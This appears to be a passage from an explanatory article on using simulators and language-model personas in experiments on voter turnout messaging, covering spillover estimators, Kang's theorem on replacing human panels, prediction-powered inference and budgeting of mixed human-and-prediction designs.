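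A single rollout provides few time points, so the method draws many overlapping subgroups of users with different treated shares and follows each group's average. Large subgroups average out individual quirks, but they overlap so much that they add little new information. Shirani and colleagues choose the group size and the form of the equation by cross-validation. They leave out one stage of the rollout, fit each candidate to the other stages, and keep the one that best predicts the omitted stage.

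This check applies only to levels of coverage that the rollout reached. If friends' influence began only once 90% of people had the message, data from a rollout that stopped at 60% would not show it. A campaign that has treated 20% of voters can use the method to estimate effects at either 40% or 100% coverage, but the estimate at 40% is safer.

Elections cause another difficulty because interest in voting rises towards election day, just as the rollout expands. Shirani and colleagues remove such trends by first estimating what would have happened without treatment. This works if the treatment effect is roughly additive to the trend, but it would fail if a reminder worked much better in the last week before the election than a month earlier.

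Simulators let them test the extrapolation itself. They built six environments with known answers:

- a social network of 1,000 language-model agents, in which the treatment ranks posts by friends' engagement;
- a model of people choosing whether to vote, on three regional networks with up to 42,971 users;
- an auction with 500 objects;
- 18,768 New York taxi routes;
- a programme that encourages 30,162 people to exercise;
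- a data centre with 1,000 servers.

In the voting model, the auction and the data centre, the difference in means and a related standard estimator often could not determine even the direction of the total effect. In the data centre, for example, speeding up one server changes how much work reaches the others, so the untreated servers no longer show what would have happened without the treatment. The new method's estimates were much closer to the total effect.

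Five of the six environments follow explicit rules, so testing an estimator does not require language models. But explicit rules can favour a particular estimator. The taxi environment calculates each route's traffic as a linear function of its neighbours' traffic, which suits an estimator whose basic version is also linear. Nobody chose such a formula for the language-model agents, so they provide a fairer test. They also take more resources to run, which limited Shirani and colleagues to 10 runs with them, compared with 100 for each of the other settings.

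### What has to be realistic

How realistic the simulator must be depends on what researchers want to learn about a design.

| Question about the design | What the simulator must get right | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the estimator miss part of the total effect? | Whether friends push each other towards voting or away from it | The size of both effects |
| How large a share does it miss? | The ratio of spillover to direct effect | The overall scale |
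| Would treating whole groups of friends help? | How many friendships stay within a group, and that ratio | The overall scale |
| Is the sample large enough? | The size of the effect and the noise | The reasons people vote |

In the earlier model, with a direct effect of 4 points and a spillover of 2, a lottery among individuals gives an estimate of 4. If researchers instead treat half of all friend groups, and three quarters of each person's friends are in the same group, treated people have 87.5% of their friends treated and untreated people have 12.5%. The estimate rises to $4+2\times0.75=5.5$, much closer to the true 6. Whether this design works depends mostly on the map of friendships, which a simulator can take from real data.

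An exaggerated effect does the most damage when researchers use it to choose a sample size. Detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a sample a hundred times larger, so a design that easily detects an effect of 5.6 points in LLM-SocioPol could be useless for detecting one of 0.56 points. Researchers should shrink the simulated effect to a realistic size before using it to plan a study.

One simulated world can prove that an estimator can fail, but an estimator's success in one world is only weak evidence that it will work in others. A good test would vary the ratio of spillover to direct effect from 0.4, as in LLM-SocioPol, to 4.7, as in the 2010 experiment. The ratio is easy to vary in a model with explicit rules but hard to vary in LLM-SocioPol.

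### Kang's theorem on replacing the test population

Developers also want to compare methods for producing messages. A program might, for example, write a slogan, receive a score from a panel of voters, and use the score to write a better one. Kang asks when replacing the human panel with simulated personas is, for such a program, no different from changing the test population.

The theorem gives two conditions. Together they are necessary and sufficient:

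1. The program sees only the panel's overall score, never individual answers or identities.
2. The score depends only on the slogan submitted, not on who or what wrote it or on what came before.

Write $w_t$ for the slogan in round $t$ and $o_t$ for its score. The second condition requires one fixed distribution $Q$ such that

$$P(o_t\mid \text{all earlier rounds},w_t)=Q(o_t\mid w_t)$$

Replacing people with personas then changes only $Q_{\text{human}}$ to $Q_{\text{persona}}$. Kang compares the swap, in this sense, to moving a study to another city.

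Both conditions can fail in practice. A program that sees individual answers might learn to tailor slogans to the few personas who react strongly to capital letters. A panel breaks the second condition if it rates slogans lower when it knows a machine wrote them, and so does a human panel that remembers last week's slogan.

The theorem does not show that personas respond as people do, because it does not require the two distributions to be similar. The slogan that personas prefer may therefore fail with voters. Even a program that scored each slogan by counting its letters would satisfy both conditions. Kang acknowledges that the result can look almost tautological but argues that it is useful because it turns a vague worry into two requirements that a developer can check.

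Kang separates this kind of validity from usefulness, which depends on how many personas take part. Suppose two slogans differ by $\Delta$ in average score and individual answers have standard deviation $\sigma$. To limit the chance of ranking them wrongly to $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$L\geq\frac{2}{\kappa}\ln\frac{1}{\delta},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

independent personas per slogan. For a difference of 0.1 on LLM-SocioPol's voting scale, a standard deviation of 1 and a 5% risk of error, that is about 1,200. More personas make it surer which slogan the personas prefer, and they add nothing about voters. The formula also assumes that personas answer independently, so 1,200 agents who read each other's posts would count for fewer.

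Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* examines what researchers must assume when predictions replace real responses, a question the theorem leaves open. Random assignment alone no longer guarantees the right effect in that case. The paper considers an assumption from medicine, where a blood test can stand in for survival in a drug trial if it captures the drug's whole effect on survival. For turnout, this would mean that people with the same predicted chance of voting are equally likely to vote whether or not they got the message. Testing this requires data on real voters.

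### Correcting simulated votes with real ones

Researchers who need human data anyway can use it to correct the predictions, a method statisticians call prediction-powered inference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists uses outside social science, such as combining satellite-based predictions for nearly every location with costly field measurements at a few.

Suppose researchers know how $n$ people actually voted and also have a model's prediction for each of them. They have predictions alone for another $N$ people from the same population. Write $\bar Y_n$ for actual turnout in the human sample, and $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ for average predicted turnout in the two groups. The estimate of turnout is

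$$\hat\mu=\bar f_N+(\bar Y_n-\bar f_n)$$

The term in brackets is the model's average error, measured on people whose votes are known. Because both groups come from the same population, the expected values of $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are equal and cancel. The estimate therefore has the same expected value as $\bar Y_n$, which is true turnout, however bad the predictions are.

To estimate a treatment effect, researchers make this correction separately for people who received the message and people who did not. In this invented example, the model greatly overestimates turnout and predicts an effect of 4 points.

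| Turnout (%) | With the message | Without it | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, people without voting data | 74.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Predicted, human sample | 74.2 | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Actual, human sample | 50.6 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| Corrected estimate | 50.4 | 49.9 | 0.5 |

The correction subtracts the model's exaggeration of the effect, which is equal in both groups. The final estimate differs slightly from the human one because, judging by the predictions, the human sample happened to contain slightly too many likely voters, especially among those who got the message.

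*This human study did not involve human subjects* calls this approach statistical calibration and contrasts it with treating simulated people as interchangeable with real ones. It cites a comparison of 156 published experiments that shows the risk of assuming they are interchangeable. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among humans.

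### How much precision the predictions add

The correction removes bias, but it adds noise if the predictions are poor. Researchers can limit this by giving the predictions a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier formula. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of votes and predictions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the variance is

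$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}-\frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\Bigl(\frac1n+\frac1N\Bigr)$$

The best weight is $\lambda=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_Y}{\sigma_f}\cdot\frac{N}{n+N}$. Putting it into the formula shows how many people a purely human study would need for the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2}$$

With 1,000 real voters, 3,000 predictions and a correlation of 0.4, the effective sample is $1{,}000/(1-0.75\times0.16)$, or about 1,136 people. Generating more predictions would increase it only slightly.

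| Correlation | Effective sample, 3,000 predictions | Effective sample, unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,031 | 1,042 |
| 0.4 | 1,136 | 1,190 |
| 0.6 | 1,370 | 1,563 |
| 0.8 | 1,923 | 2,778 |

The relevant correlation is between people's predicted and actual votes within each treatment group. A model can therefore get the message's effect completely wrong and still help if it can tell likely voters from unlikely ones. But for an effect as small as Facebook's, a correlation of 0.4 would reduce the number of people needed per group only from 260,000 to about 218,000, even with unlimited predictions.

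### The gain in the vaccination trials

Batistoni and colleagues measured this gain in the two vaccination trials whose effects their models had failed to predict. In Sweden, they combined the real outcomes of 1,657 people with predictions for another 4,972. The largest gain was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants.

| Source of the predictions | Gain in effective sample, Sweden |
|---|---|
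| Models trained on the corpus of other studies | 0–2% |
| Models trained on the corpus, then the pilot | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o without further training | 6–11% |
| Models trained on the pilot | 6–15% |
| Regression on four survey questions | 9–15% |

The method in the last row uses no language model, only the four questions about attitudes to vaccination and an indicator for each treatment. Its gain was within 3 percentage points of the best model's in every treatment group. Across 85 combinations of model, training and treatment, the formula predicted the gain to within 0.01 on average, so the source of the predictions affected the gain only through the correlation it achieved. GPT-4o's predicted vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 points, but it ranked people well enough to help.

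The 15% gain from pilot training required training the models on the outcomes of another 1,657 participants. Adding these people directly to the human sample would have doubled its size, a far larger gain. GPT-4o's gain was smaller but needed no pilot.

Predictions are also more useful as probabilities than as yes-or-no answers. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced each predicted probability with a yes or no drawn at random with that probability, the average gain of the pilot-trained models fell from 10% to 2%. LLM-SocioPol's yes-or-no votes would lose information in the same way.

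Predictions of turnout can also add precision only if they contain information missing from the experiment's own analysis, which may already use voting records. In the 2012 Facebook experiment, adjusting for a single variable, past voting, narrowed the interval for the direct effect about as much as adding 20% more participants would have. A language model would have to improve on this to be worth adding, perhaps by drawing on interviews or open-ended answers that are hard to use in a regression.

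### Planning a mixed experiment

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) recommend treating language model predictions as an extra measurement within a randomised experiment, not as a replacement for its participants. Their software, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven estimators and helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions.

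Their guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), suggests starting with a pilot of about 100 people to measure the correlation. It calls the reduction in variance modest for correlations above 0.3, substantial above 0.5 and large above 0.7. With unlimited predictions, the formula gives gains of 10%, 33% and 96% at these thresholds. The Swedish models trained on the pilot reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.39.

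Van Loon and Kanopka also advise predicting each person's outcome twice, with and without the message. Someone whom the model considers a likely voter in one case will usually be a likely voter in the other, so subtracting the two predictions removes most of the variation between people. If $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the two predictions, $m$ is the number of people with predictions only, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of real people in the two groups, the variance of the estimated effect at full weight is

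$$\frac{\text{Var}(S_1-S_0)}{m}+\frac{\text{Var}(Y_1-S_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\text{Var}(Y_0-S_0)}{n_0}$$

The second prediction makes the first term small even with few simulated people. The other two terms shrink only if the predictions improve or more real people take part. If the model predicts better in one treatment group than the other, the guide recommends a separate weight for each group.

In the guide's budget example, each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The best use of $5,000 is 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones, which gives a standard error 28% lower than 1,000 people without predictions and is as precise as using about 1,900 people. But the example uses invented data with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77. At a correlation of 0.35, which is closer to the Swedish figure, the formula for a single prediction gives an effective sample of only about 1,090.

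The method is valid only if the people with predictions but no observed outcomes come from the same population as the human sample, treatment is assigned at random in both groups, and the model has not used the outcomes that researchers later use to correct it. LLM-SocioPol's users, whose traits date from 1994, would fail the first condition for an experiment on today's voters. If the simulated population were more educated than the human sample, and the model predicted stronger responses from educated people, the difference in education would bias the estimated effect.

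### When people influence each other

Interference undermines the method because the formula for the effective sample treats people as independent, but friends and neighbours often make the same choice. In Ghana, where vaccination varied greatly between villages, the 373 people in the human sample came from only 45 villages. Some models appeared to gain up to 21%, but Batistoni and colleagues could not distinguish any of the gains from zero. In one treatment group, only 3 of 81 people had been vaccinated, which left very little information for correcting the predictions.

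Choosing participants better would have reduced the standard error much more than any model. When the researchers spread the same number of people across 134 villages, the standard error fell by 31% to 41%. Achieving the same reduction by sampling whole villages would typically have required 2.7 times as many outcomes.

The other difficulty is that the human data can correct only some of the model's estimated effects. In an experiment that treats half of a connected population, researchers learn the model's error when half of each person's friends have the message, but not when everyone has it.

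Suppose baseline turnout among real people is 40%. Getting a message raises their turnout by 4 points (the direct effect), and having all their friends get it raises their turnout by 2 points (the spillover). A simulator has the right baseline, but its direct effect is 8 points and its spillover is 1 point.

| Turnout (%) | Real | Simulated | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, half of friends treated | 45 | 48.5 | −3.5 |
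| Untreated, half of friends treated | 41 | 40.5 | +0.5 |
| Everyone treated | 46 | 49 | unknown |
| No one treated | 40 | 40 | unknown |

If researchers apply the two known corrections to the last two rows, they get 45.5% and 40.5%, a total effect of 5 points, while the true effect is 6. The human data replace the simulated direct effect with the real one but leave the simulated spillover of 1 point unchanged. For LLM-SocioPol, this would correct the inflated direct effect but not the influence of friends.

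To correct for the spillover as well, researchers would have to treat whole towns, or other groups with few outside ties, and leave others untreated. Some real people would then live under nearly full coverage and others under almost none. Each group would count as about one observation, so researchers would need to correlate predicted and actual turnout across groups. A study of 40 towns could estimate that correlation only roughly, much as the Ghanaian trial did with its 45 villages.
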